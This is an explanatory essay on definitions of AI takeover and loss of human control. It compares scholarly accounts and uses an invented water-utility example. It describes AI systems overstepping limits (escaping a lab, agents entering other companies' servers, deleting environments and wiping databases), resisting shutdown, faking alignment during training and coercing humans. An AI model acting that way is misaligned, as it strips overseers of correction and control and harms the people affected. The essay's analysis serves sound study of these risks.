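# What "AI takeover" would mean: control of machines, decisions and organisations, and the loss of human control

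## What people mean by an AI takeover

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, rather than humans, come to make or determine the decisions that matter most for the future. This has not happened, but philosophers, AI researchers and official bodies discuss it as a possibility. They use the phrase, and its near-synonym "loss of control", for very different events.

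At one end of the range, an AI system takes power by force. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), imagines a system that is kept in a high-security laboratory, where it does no useful work and undergoes safety tests, but still escapes and takes over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the problems that very rapid AI progress would raise, describes some of the steps such a takeover could involve. The system pretends during training to share its developers' aims, and by the time anyone notices, it could have copied itself many times and compromised the controls that would shut it down. It then coerces humans, and the takeover would be obvious to anyone watching.

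At the other end is a gradual takeover in which no AI system escapes. Ministries, courts, banks and electricity companies hand their work to AI systems, one office at a time, because the systems are quicker and cheaper. Each handover is lawful, and most look sensible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence step by step, describes a possible outcome in which AI systems draft and interpret laws that no human can understand, and the state avoids human input because humans cause errors and delay. Citizens are still there, but they can no longer change what the state does.

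Most people would call the laboratory escape a takeover, but whether the slow handover is one depends on the definition. The definitions use two technical terms. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting in the world, for instance by using software, sending messages or running equipment. A program that buys a train ticket, notices that the train is cancelled and books a hotel is an agent, but one that only answers a question about train times hardly is. A misaligned AI is a system whose effective goals differ from what its developers or users intend. A system can be misaligned without malice, for example if a hospital trains it to shorten a waiting list and it learns to strike patients off the list.

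### Four definitions

Under a broad definition from the literature on takeover scenarios, an AI takeover has occurred if AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and their goals are undesirable by human standards. A takeover need not be violent, fast or planned. The definition covers both a sudden seizure of control by one very intelligent system and a world in which many AI systems run companies, factories and police forces and slowly acquire more influence than the people who put them there.

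The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, defines takeover more narrowly as "AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so". Bales sets aside two other ways people could lose power. A group of humans might use AI systems to seize power, or the spread of AI might make the world so complex that humans struggle to understand and shape it. The slow handover resembles the second of these, so under this definition it can disempower people without being a takeover. Bales also treats AI systems gaining power and humans losing it as separate events, so the claim that one leads to the other needs an argument.

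Carlsmith describes an AI system as having "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its capabilities or acquiring resources without permission. If this happens on a large enough scale, and humans and better-behaved AI systems fail to correct it, rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Carlsmith sometimes calls this outcome "AI takeover" but prefers "loss of control", because "takeover" suggests a single coordinated effort. Many AI systems with different aims could each take a little power and together hold all of it, while still fighting and trading among themselves. Humans became the dominant species in much the same way, without any one group organising it.

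*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI takeover as the risk that advanced AI is misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. Such AI can outsmart humans, may prefer to be fully in control, and may therefore choose to disempower the people trying to control it. The paper separately lists the risk of *human* takeover by whoever controls superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person).

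| | Broad definition | Bales | Carlsmith | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | AI systems make the most consequential decisions | AI systems gain power and humans lose it | Rogue AI systems are the dominant actors | AI systems are fully in control |
| Seized or handed over? | Either | Seized | Seized at some point, perhaps after large voluntary grants | Seized |
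| Do the AI systems have their own goals? | Yes | Yes | Yes, possibly many conflicting ones | Yes, misaligned ones |
| Can humans reverse it? | Left open | Left open | Humans have failed to correct it | Left open |
| Whose interests suffer? | Humans', by definition | Humans' in the main case, but the value question stays open | The test is what users and designers intended | Humans' |

### Five points of difference

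All four definitions put AI systems where humans used to be, but "deciding" is ambiguous, because the person with the right to decide often isn't the one who determines the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions", meaning the practical ability to determine what happens. In its model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate. The superior learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the option she likes best. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since a blind choice would probably be worse. The subordinate's choice therefore goes through with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

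In an invented example, a superior looks properly into one case in five, and the subordinate knows the facts in nine cases out of ten. The subordinate then settles 72% of the cases, although the superior has given up no formal right. Overload and urgency raise that share. Aghion and Tirole had human subordinates in mind, though an official who signs what an AI system drafts is in a similar position to the superior. But deferring makes sense only while the two sides' aims overlap to some extent, and a misaligned AI system's aims may not overlap enough with the official's.

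The gap between formal and effective control is widest in a bureaucratic organisation, meaning one that works through offices, written rules, files and a chain of command, such as a ministry, an army or a large company. Aghion and Tirole drew on the sociologist Max Weber, who noted that officials can exert substantial control over a bureaucracy even though they own none of the means of administration. Their control comes largely from information. An AI system that reads every file and writes every summary could have the same advantage without holding any office. A definition of takeover based on who "makes" the decisions therefore has to include effective control as well as formal approval, or it will miss a gradual handover.

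Carlsmith gives the most useful account of whether AI systems seize power or receive it, because he treats the difference as a matter of degree. His cases range from an AI system escaping a laboratory to AI systems going rogue after humans have voluntarily given them control of companies, governments, courts and armed forces. Power granted voluntarily makes it easier to seize more. For example, an AI system can more easily sabotage a laboratory's cybersecurity if it already does most of the security work. But if AI systems receive all this power and never misbehave, Carlsmith does not count the result as a loss of control, even if it turns out badly. He thinks writers on alignment have too often conflated stopping AI systems from seizing power with making things go well once they legitimately have it.

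That boundary is sensible for someone studying AI misbehaviour, but policy documents draw it elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both "passively ceding control" and AI systems actively undermining it as loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes the same distinction. In passive cases, people delegate important decisions because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the systems. In active cases, the systems circumvent or oppose oversight. These documents and Carlsmith's essay therefore use the same phrase for two different sets of events.

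Whether AI systems have goals of their own matters a great deal to a seizure of control and much less to a gradual handover. Bales sets out the usual argument for expecting a seizure: some AI systems will choose actions because those actions promote a goal, and money, technology and influence help with almost any goal. Bales is not fully persuaded, and guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably. Much depends on how broad the goals are. A trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, has some reason to seek control of a great deal. A system whose goal is to give advice on one trade within the next minute has almost no reason to. Yet Bales concedes that many systems with narrow goals might together deprive humanity of its influence over civilisation without any of them aiming to, which would be a slow handover, and leaves that possibility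 for other work.

Most definitions of an AI takeover leave out reversibility, though they should address it. If AI systems ran a country badly for six years and the voters then took the work back, those years would count under the broad definition as a takeover on the scale of that country. Official usage is stricter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, reserves "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of people who survive: they have lost meaningful influence, and they have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. People living through the events could not observe that a loss was permanent, but they could check whether decisions can still be reversed,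 for example whether a court can still strike down a rule or a ministry can still switch a system off and do the job some other way.

Definitions also differ in whether they depend on whose interests the outcome serves. The broad definition includes harm, so AI systems that ran everything in pursuit of goals humans would applaud would not count as having taken over. That makes it impossible to ask whether a takeover might be benign, which some writers want to ask. Bales mostly keeps value separate from power, and remarks that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is a different case from a democracy losing it. Carlsmith goes by what users and designers intended. This is easier to apply, but it has the odd consequence that an AI system built by a doomsday cult to destroy the world has not gone rogue if it does so. Each of these definitions has difficulty with at least some lawful, benevolent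 or human-led cases.

### AI agents in late 2026

AI agents already act independently enough to cause trouble without being told to. During a test at the AI company OpenAI in the summer of 2026, agents found an unexpected way to communicate, gained access to the internet and spent days inside another company's servers. Other leading developers have reported agents that went beyond their approved limits, and a United Nations panel called such reports an early warning of loss of human control. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 incident reports from January 2025 to September 2026. In 13 of them the agent carried on rather than stopping, and in six it could not have finished its task within its permitted scope. In 20 of the 22, the surrounding computer environment let the forbidden action take effect, so lax boundaries contributed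 to the harm. The audit cannot show how common such behaviour is, because it covers only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote up. These incidents also fall far short of a takeover. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described the evidence as relevant to particular component capabilities, not as proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

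In each of these incidents, humans lost control of a system for a time but kept control of their society. It is also possible for every AI system in a country to follow its instructions exactly while people lose control of the country as a whole. Controlling a society may not require controlling every machine in it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a framework in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. Counting the machines, files and offices that AI systems run is therefore not enough to tell whether a takeover has happened.

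## What it is to be in control, and to lose control

If people can keep control of their society without running every machine in it, control must be more than giving orders to machines. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Ze Shen Chin, Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Coleman Snell, criticises even long discussions of losing control of AI for rarely explaining what control is. It defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve those goals reliably.

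Each part of the definition rules something out. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. A gambler who wins the lottery reached a goal by luck and could not do so reliably. Whether a goal is attainable depends on who sets it and when. Landing on the Moon was a fantasy for most of history but a realistic plan by the middle of the twentieth century. The definition sets no general standard for "plausibly" or "reliably". An engineer may want a machine to work 95% of the time, while a traveller just wants to arrive unless something extraordinary happens.

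Chin and colleagues use "entity" for whoever sets a goal and "system" for whatever the entity uses to reach it. An entity can be a person, a company or a loose group such as the world's mathematicians. The two can overlap. When the United States government set the goal of putting a man on the Moon, the system that achieved it included parts of that government and up to 400,000 workers. A system can also contain smaller entities with their own goals, such as the drivers in a delivery company's system. A thermostat contains no entities, because it only holds a temperature that somebody else chose. AI agents are tools in someone's system, but they also count as entities within it if their behaviour is goal-directed enough, whether or not they are conscious.

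Some social theorists deny that anyone controls a government or a public debate. They argue that outsiders can disturb such a system, but that it then responds according to its own logic. They recommend instead watching how the system works and shaping the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues answer that this is close to what they mean by control. The answer is fair, but it shows how little their notion of control requires, since steering people with bonuses and deadlines counts, just as commanding them does.

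### Four requirements, and a water utility

In an invented example, a city of 400,000 people owns a water utility. The board wants to supply safe water at decent pressure and an affordable price for decades. It hands the work to three AI agents: one runs the pumps and valves, one plans which mains to replace and when, and one buys pipe, chemicals and electricity. In the terms of the definition, the board is the entity, and the agents, the pumps and the remaining staff are its system. To be in control, the board must be able to set and reset its goals. Its system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, a wide enough range of responses to cope with what happens, and parts whose goals fit those of the whole.

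**Setting and resetting goals.** Goals come in layers. For example, filling a tank by six o'clock serves a plan to cut leaks, which serves the aim of getting through a dry decade, which serves the ideal of clean water for everyone. When a lower goal becomes impossible or pointless, an entity in control replaces it to save the higher one. If the road to the airport is closed, a tourist can change route or book a later flight, but will miss the holiday by insisting on the original route. Some entities cannot set goals at all, such as a parliament that cannot meet, and others keep setting goals they have no chance of reaching.

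AI can contribute to all of these failures. A company may overrate what it can do because its AI tools seem so productive. It may take its strategy from an AI-written plan built around revenue and market share, which are easy to measure, and drift away from what its owners care about. Or it may buy an expensive system that pursues one set of goals and costs too much to change. Suppose the water board resolves, because of a drought, to put full reservoirs ahead of low bills. The work in the streets would go on as before, because the planning agent has arranged five years of contracts around low bills, its supplier wants eighteen months to rework it, and the engineers who used to draw up the plan have retired.

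**A working loop.** The idea of a control loop comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In a control loop, a system senses its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and then senses again to measure the effect. To decide, it needs a model of its surroundings good enough to predict what its actions will do. Any stage can fail. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the crew lost control of the aircraft. A doctor can choose the right antibiotic but give it too late to save the patient.

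When AI takes over a stage of the loop, it can introduce its own errors. Police forces have wrongly arrested people after facial recognition systems misidentified them. In 2018 the driving system of an Uber test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit and killed her, but did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. In the water utility, a pressure sensor fails in an old district, and the pump agent replaces the missing readings with its own forecasts. For three weeks the agent runs the pumps on those forecasts, and the control room display shows a steady line while water leaks away under the street.

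In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment of a cloud service, which caused an outage of more than 13 hours. Chin and colleagues place this incident under goal-setting, because they treat it as an agent resetting some of Amazon's goals, but it seems to belong here. Amazon presumably wanted the same things afterwards as before, and the failure was a destructive intervention. Chin and colleagues do allow that one event can fall under several requirements, depending on which part of the organisation one looks at. The four requirements are therefore more useful as a checklist for finding weaknesses than as a way of sorting incidents.

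**Requisite variety.** A perfectly working loop is no use if the system has no adequate response. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby stated this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of different states something can be in or actions it can take. In the simplest version, each disturbance leads to a different result if the response stays the same. If *D* disturbances can occur and the system has *R* responses, the number of different results cannot fall below *D* ÷ *R*. With twelve disturbances and four responses, there will be at least three different results, however well the system chooses. If only one result is acceptable, such as normal pressure at every tap, the utility needs twelve responses. Real responses often deal with several problems at once, so the count should not be taken literally. But a system can still run out of responses however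 well it chooses among them, and the remedy then is to add responses or reduce the disturbances.

Speed and reach matter as well as the number of available responses. A heating system that checks the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however powerful it is. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do in practice (its effective variety). If the utility owns diesel generators but its cost rules forbid the pump agent to start them, the generators add nothing to its effective variety in a power cut.

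AI usually widens the range of responses available in normal conditions, but it can narrow that range when something goes wrong. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that an AI assistant handled two-thirds of its customer service chats, 2.3 million in the first month, and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, where staff had averaged eleven. Klarna cut its headcount, but service then got worse, particularly on unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people. An individual's range of responses can narrow too. In one of the randomised trials that Chin and colleagues cite, people who had worked on fractions with an AI assistant solved 57% of the test problems once the researchers took it away, against 73% for people who had never had it. Neither case shows a lasting loss, because the trial found a short-term effect on one kind of task and Klarna could still find people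 to hire.

AI can also make an organisation's surroundings harder to cope with. Courts face fake evidence that is easy to produce and hard to check, and scientific journals receive floods of machine-written papers. The water utility has this problem and has also lost some of its own ability to cope. It once had crews who could run all sixty of its pumping stations by hand, but now has crews for only six. Contractors' AI agents send 4,000 bids for a job that used to attract forty, and no one on the staff can read them. Then the company that supplies the utility's own agents has an outage, and 54 stations have nobody to run them.

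**Alignment of the parts.** The parts of a system need not share all its goals. A delivery driver may want to learn the guitar, which doesn't matter to the company as long as he practises after work. Problems arise when goals conflict. A part may work against the whole, like a driver who steals parcels, or two parts may work against each other, like one manager who keeps hiring while another keeps firing. The cause is often a poor measure of performance. If the company pays drivers for each barcode they scan at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan a parcel there, keep it and still be paid. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy did not allow, presumably because its training favoured sounding helpful.

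In the utility, the pump agent has a target for electricity costs, so it pumps hard at night, when electricity is cheap, and the surges crack old mains. The buying agent has a target for unit prices, so it orders thinner pipe. The planning agent has a target for the number of repairs finished on time, which it meets easily because so many repairs are needed. All three meet their targets while bursts and bills go up. Each would stop at once if an operator told it to, so in the usual sense of the phrase, nobody has lost control of an AI system.

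The board could impose tighter rules, but rules that control the parts more closely also limit what they can do. A strict limit on pressure at night would protect the mains but slow the response to a large fire. So an organisation sometimes has to give up control of details to keep control of what it cares about. A shepherd with a good dog does not direct each sheep, and would probably move the flock less well if they tried to.

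### Whose control, and of what

On this account, whether humans are in control can only be answered once someone specifies which humans and which goals. Chin and colleagues use the *Titanic* as an illustration. The ship could have stayed afloat with four watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five. If it had opened only four, the crew would have lost control of some compartments but probably still reached New York. Instead, the ship sank and the captain died, while some passengers lost their luggage and arrived late but still got to America.

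Chin and colleagues consider control at three scales: a single person, a coordinated group and humanity as a whole. A single person runs the whole control loop alone, while a group such as a company or a state depends on members who have goals of their own. Humanity has no central authority and nobody designed its control loop, but it has sometimes acted as if it had one. After scientists detected that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer has been recovering. The account is most speculative about how AI might affect control at this largest scale. Chin and colleagues fear that a few similar AI systems will replace many human decision-makers, so that errors that used to vary from person to person will be repeated everywhere. Three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the language models that businesses used through programming interfaces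 in late 2025, which makes this possible but does not show that it happens. They also cite a 2023 experiment with roughly 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed shifted people's political attitudes, and the shift lasted after they switched it off. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can influence its users' political views, but much weaker evidence that humanity's goals are drifting.

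Gaining control at one scale can mean losing it at another, for instance when a government uses AI to watch its citizens. But people can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. When the utility's agents go down and its pumping stations fail, the board, the staff and the residents all lose control of the water supply, and the agents, which are not running, control nothing. This is a loss of human control but not a takeover, because no AI system is deciding anything. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* makes the general claim that disruption alone can cause humans to lose control. The literature survey in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes a different idea, "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it. That would be a takeover or something close to it.

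### Narrower definitions

Most official documents use the phrase much more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its discussion to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and leaves over-reliance on AI mostly to a separate section on human autonomy. It lists three conditions that would allow such a loss. The system must be able to undermine control, such as by deceiving its overseers or copying itself to other computers. It must tend to use these abilities that way. And people must deploy it where it can do harm, which depends on how critical the setting is, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do. The water utility's pump agent easily meets the third condition, since it runs critical infrastructure with wide permissions. But it shows no tendency to resist anyone, so nothing that happened in the city was a loss of control on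 this definition.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models uses a looser definition, in which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the wording matters with the case of a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The EU code's definition arguably covers this incident, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. The definition in the 2025 edition of the international report included "no clear path to regaining control", so it did not cover the incident, because regaining control was simple. Usage in other industries does not settle the definition, since the phrase can refer to a skidding car, a runaway nuclear reaction or a leak of personal data. An AI policy specialist interviewed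 for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI loss of control from public sources, still called the concept "poorly defined to date".

Stix and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, respond by grading losses on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to halt the harmful process it has already started. They divide the range into three bands. *Deviation* covers harm that people can contain fairly easily. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain, though doing so is difficult and may take great resources. *Strict loss of control* covers maximally severe and permanent events, such as human extinction.

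A review of 130 works, done to place real examples on the scales, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage, which served as a stand-in for severity. The formula 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴) converts the damage into a score out of 100, where 100 stands for $550 trillion. The line between deviation and bounded loss falls at $1.4 billion, or a score of 62. The dollar figure is a 2011 American government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation.

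The grading can help a ministry decide which incidents deserve an emergency response, but it has a serious flaw as a measure of control, which Stix and colleagues partly acknowledge. They had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both scales. The graph therefore cannot show an event that does little damage but is very hard to reverse, such as a city's gradual loss of the ability to run its own water supply. They also exclude human disempowerment because it is too uncertain. Their least damaging scenario costs $30 billion, so none of the 12 falls in the deviation band, although most real incidents so far probably would.

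### Does every failure count?

The broad definition has the opposite problem, because it covers too much. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that losses of control happen all the time, and their examples include people missing trains, companies damaging goods and governments losing elections. If all of these count as loss of control, the phrase seems to mean little more than "something went wrong", and warnings about it will sound like the "crying wolf" that Stix and colleagues worry about.

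Read strictly, the definition is narrower than those examples suggest. It requires reliable success, and in the formal version an entity is in control of a goal if it has a system with a high chance of achieving it, even if the attempt then fails. A commuter who misses one train a year is still in control of getting to work, and one burst main on a well-run water network is not a loss of control. The word "loss" narrows the definition further, because it requires that the entity once had control. A utility that has leaked a fifth of its water since 1950 has not lost control of leakage to its AI agents. The agents are to blame only if the utility could do something reliably before they came and cannot do it now. An auditor could apply that test, and many institutional failures do not count as loss of control under it.

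The definition is also too generous because people can adjust their goals to whatever is on offer, and this flaw matters more for the argument about AI. Suppose the water board learns to ask only for things the agents readily provide. It sets attainable goals and reliably achieves them, so the definition counts it as in control, and it may feel more in control than ever. Chin and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that lower goals have to serve higher ones. Someone drawn into extremism by a video feed therefore loses control when their new goals no longer serve their lasting wish for a peaceful society. But if their highest goals have changed too, there is nothing left to compare the lower ones with. A better test is whether the board could still have chosen differently and succeeded, which depends on the range of things it could do, including things it doesn't currently want to do.

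### When a loss is permanent

Since no one can prevent every failure, Chin and colleagues think the important question is whether an entity can recover from its failures. They borrow from mathematics the distinction between stable systems, in which a disturbance dies away, and unstable ones, in which it grows. Klarna recovered from its mistake within a year or two, but an entity would not recover from a failure that removed its means of repair.

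*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, describes the extreme case, in which people are permanently disempowered. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. To have meaningful influence, people must be able, through suitable institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates, but they need not supervise every action or understand every component. Depending on AI, delegating to it temporarily or losing control for a time is not enough for permanent disempowerment. People can also keep formal authority after losing their influence, so formal authority is little evidence that they still have it.

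The Sienickis use two quantities to keep the two parts separate. *H* is how much influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. *Q* is the probability that, given some hazardous process, people avoid losing their influence permanently, so the probability of permanent loss is 1 − *Q*. The two can change independently. One city might leave every decision about water to its agents for ten years, which makes its *H* low, but keep its *Q* high by retaining trained crews, readable plans and a contract that lets it take the work back. In another city, the board still debates targets every spring, so *H* is fairly high, but *Q* is falling because the last people who could run the pumps are leaving and no rival supplier remains. A regulator that measured only how many decisions humans made would worry about the first city, even though the second is at greater risk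 of permanent loss.

Neither quantity has an agreed scale, and *H* does not specify how influence is spread among people, so it does not settle how to treat a world in which a few people have all of it. Permanence is also hard to establish. As the Sienickis point out, a society that has not recovered by a certain date may still recover later, and anyone who claims that it never will has to explain what would prevent recovery. That claim would nearly always be false for a single city, which could hire engineers from elsewhere or ask the national government to step in, but humanity as a whole would have no outside help.

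### Control that people should not have

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, disputes that more control is always better. People who worry about AI usually assume that it is good to have as much control as possible and bad to lose it, but in the rest of life people admire self-control and object to one person having complete control over another. Nyholm suggests that wanting complete control over humanoid robots might be wrong in itself, because of what it represents, while control over an AI system that works as an extension of its user might be a kind of self-control and so a virtue. His "new control problem" is to say when complete control over robots and AI is unambiguously good.

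The worry about robots is debatable, since much control over other people is harmless too, as when a parent holds a small child's hand beside a road. The worry also has little bearing on pumps, but the wider point does apply to the water utility, because control, as defined, does not require a good goal. A board that reliably used its agents to cut off the districts that had voted against the mayor would be fully in control of its water supply. The residents of those districts would be better off if it lost that control.

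## Power to act and power over people

A water board that cuts off districts for voting against the mayor has power in two senses. It has the power to move water around the city, and it has power over the residents, who may vote differently next time to keep their water. Arguments about AI takeover often start with one sense of the word and finish with the other. Bales wrote *AI takeover and human disempowerment* largely to separate the two senses. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain great power, and asks whether humans would then lose theirs. Earlier writers had mostly tried to show that AI systems might gain power, and had more or less assumed that humans would lose power as a result.

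The simple argument for a human loss has two premises:

- AI systems will gain power.
- Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.

The conclusion is that humans will lose power. Bales says that power has a "dual nature" if the second premise is true. He avoids the more familiar term "zero-sum" because it would require a common unit for gains and losses, and what one side gains may not be the same thing that the other side loses. AI systems could gain power at the expense of animals rather than humans, but if they gained power everywhere and somebody lost each time, humans would probably be among the losers. A worse problem for the argument is that "power" means different things in its two premises.

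### The equivocation

Power-to is the capacity to do a wide range of things, a notion Bales takes from the political theorists Hanna Pitkin and Peter Morriss. Power-over, which he takes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, is the capacity to get other people to do what they would not otherwise do.

One person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. In Bales's example, a researcher develops a cure for cancer and becomes rich, so she can do many things she couldn't do before. Her patients are healthier, so they can do more too.

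Power-over need not leave the person subject to it worse off. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players consent, and the coach uses this authority to improve their skills and further their careers. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales therefore reserves "domination" for illegitimate power-over. He mostly stays neutral on what makes power illegitimate but, drawing on Allen and the philosopher Philip Pettit, suggests that it matters whether the powerful party can ignore the interests of the people under it.

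The instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, is about power-to. The premise that one party's gain is another's loss is true of domination, or illegitimate power-over. The simple argument is therefore that AI systems will gain power-to, that whoever gains illegitimate power-over takes power from somebody, and so that humans will lose power. The conclusion does not follow because "power" changes its meaning partway through the argument, which Bales calls an equivocation.

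Bales concludes that power-over as such has a dual nature, but this is slightly too broad, because the coach in his own example has power over the players without disempowering them. Having power over people entails disempowering them only when that power is domination. This further weakens the simple argument, since an AI system might acquire power over people legitimately. Showing that AI systems will be rich, numerous and clever is not enough to show that people will lose anything.

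### Three kinds of disempowerment

On Pettit's account, **domination** requires only the ability to interfere with someone at will, so a kindly master who leaves a slave alone still dominates the slave. If AI systems ran armies and economies and had no need to consider human interests, they would plausibly dominate people in this sense from the start, as the philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued. Bales suggests that AI systems that cared about people might prevent this by building institutions to restrain the others. But he thinks the case for this kind of domination is fairly clear, so he concentrates on whether AI systems would actively exercise illegitimate power.

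**Incapacitation** means that people lose the ability to build good day-to-day lives. They can no longer get food and shelter, form friendships or find something worthwhile to do.

**Disenfranchisement**, in Bales's sense, means that humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. It requires that no humans play a central part, so a human dictator who controlled every AI system would not disenfranchise humanity, even though nearly everyone would be left without a say. Extinction would almost certainly bring disenfranchisement. Disenfranchisement would also make extinction more likely, because people who want humanity to survive now make many important decisions.

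AI systems might also steer civilisation by shaping what people believe and want, and therefore what they choose. The water board that learned to want only what its agents could easily provide would be a small example. Bales does not count this kind of influence as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues.

The three kinds can occur separately. People in a town might have good schools and pleasant work but no influence over the AI systems that govern the country. They would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Or a parliament might keep its full authority while machines buy up the farmland and food runs short.

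### Seeking power over people

Bales replaces the simple argument with two better ones. In one, AI systems seek power over people as a means to something else. They might want human labour, such as engineers to repair the pumps in a mine that an AI system runs. They might also want to remove a threat, because people who act freely could shut a system down or build a rival to it.

Whether this would be domination depends on what makes power legitimate. Allen mentions a view on which power over someone is domination unless the holder exercises it *for* that person's benefit. On this view, AI systems that pursued their own goals would dominate their workers however well they paid them. On a looser view, it is enough that the person benefits, so a well-paid engineer at the mine might not be dominated. Bales prefers the stricter view and weighs the benefit against the harm of domination. But ordinary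 employers also hire people mainly for profit, so on the stricter view many of them dominate their staff too, and domination by AI systems could be real yet no worse than a normal job.

This would not be enough to incapacitate people. AI systems could get human labour by paying wages, which might even improve people's lives. The systems might be able to protect themselves just by restricting access to a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do.

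They would go further if their goals were wide in scope. A wide goal covers long periods and large areas, and more is always better, as with the trading system's goal of making as much money as possible. A system that pursues such a goal as hard as it can has a reason to extract as much work from people as possible, and to suppress even minor interference, because it makes the result slightly worse. Scope in Bales's sense also includes how much weight a system gives to tiny changes in probability. A system with the narrow goal of advising on one trade would not seize a power station to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

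Wide goals matter for disenfranchisement for the same reason. A system needs to control civilisation only if its goal depends on what civilisation does. Bales allows two exceptions. First, many systems with narrow goals might together deprive humanity of its influence without any of them aiming to, as in the slow handover. Second, if seizing control were very easy, a coalition of systems with narrow goals might sign a binding contract to take over and use their power to serve every member's goal. He thinks this second scenario relies on strong assumptions about the systems' power and ability to coordinate.

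#### Neither too weak nor too strong

This argument works only within a certain range of AI capabilities, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". AI systems below this range are too weak to acquire power over people. Systems above it can do all the work better than people can, and no one can threaten them, so they have no use for power over people.

If AI improves gradually, it will presumably pass through the zone in which it can overpower humans but still needs them. But the zone may not exist, because any system able to overpower humans might already be too capable to need them. Or people might lose power only temporarily, until the systems no longer need them and leave them alone. Even if some systems are in the zone, stronger ones may determine what happens to people, and those in the zone may use AI labour instead of human labour.

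Bales also mentions that a system could be strong in the abilities it needs to seize power and weak in others. This seems to be the best reason to think the zone exists. A system might be able to take over a bank's computers long before it could replace the electricians who maintain the bank's wiring. It would then be able to coerce people and have a use for their work.

#### Force against trade

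Even in the Goldilocks zone, an AI system might do better to trade with people than to coerce them. Bales compares AI systems with countries, which sometimes go to war for what another country produces but often just buy it. War is expensive even for the winner, and people would probably try to shut down an AI system that attacked them. They would use the AI systems they still controlled, and if several advanced systems were competing, people might ally with some against others.

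Trade can also make peace more durable, because a war would interrupt it. Bales cites economic research which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that having many trading partners can make it more likely, because a country then depends less on each one. He takes this to suggest that trade would be most pacifying in a world with a single advanced AI system. This is in tension with his point about alliances, because people in that world would have no rival system to ally with. With many advanced systems, people could find allies, but the systems could also trade with each other and need people less.

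Another limit of trade as a protection is that it works only while people have something to sell. In the labour argument, the work they can sell is also what makes them worth coercing. Once AI systems no longer need human work, they have less reason either to enslave people or to look after them.

Trade can also be a way of exercising power. Critics have said this of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and of China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of loans and construction abroad. AI systems might use debt, prices and social manipulation to control people without violence. But anyone who predicts this needs a more complicated argument, which explains how people would lose so much power through ordinary economic relations.

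### Losing out without being controlled

In Bales's other argument, AI systems gain power to act, and people lose power because of how the systems gain or use theirs. This can happen without the systems controlling anyone.

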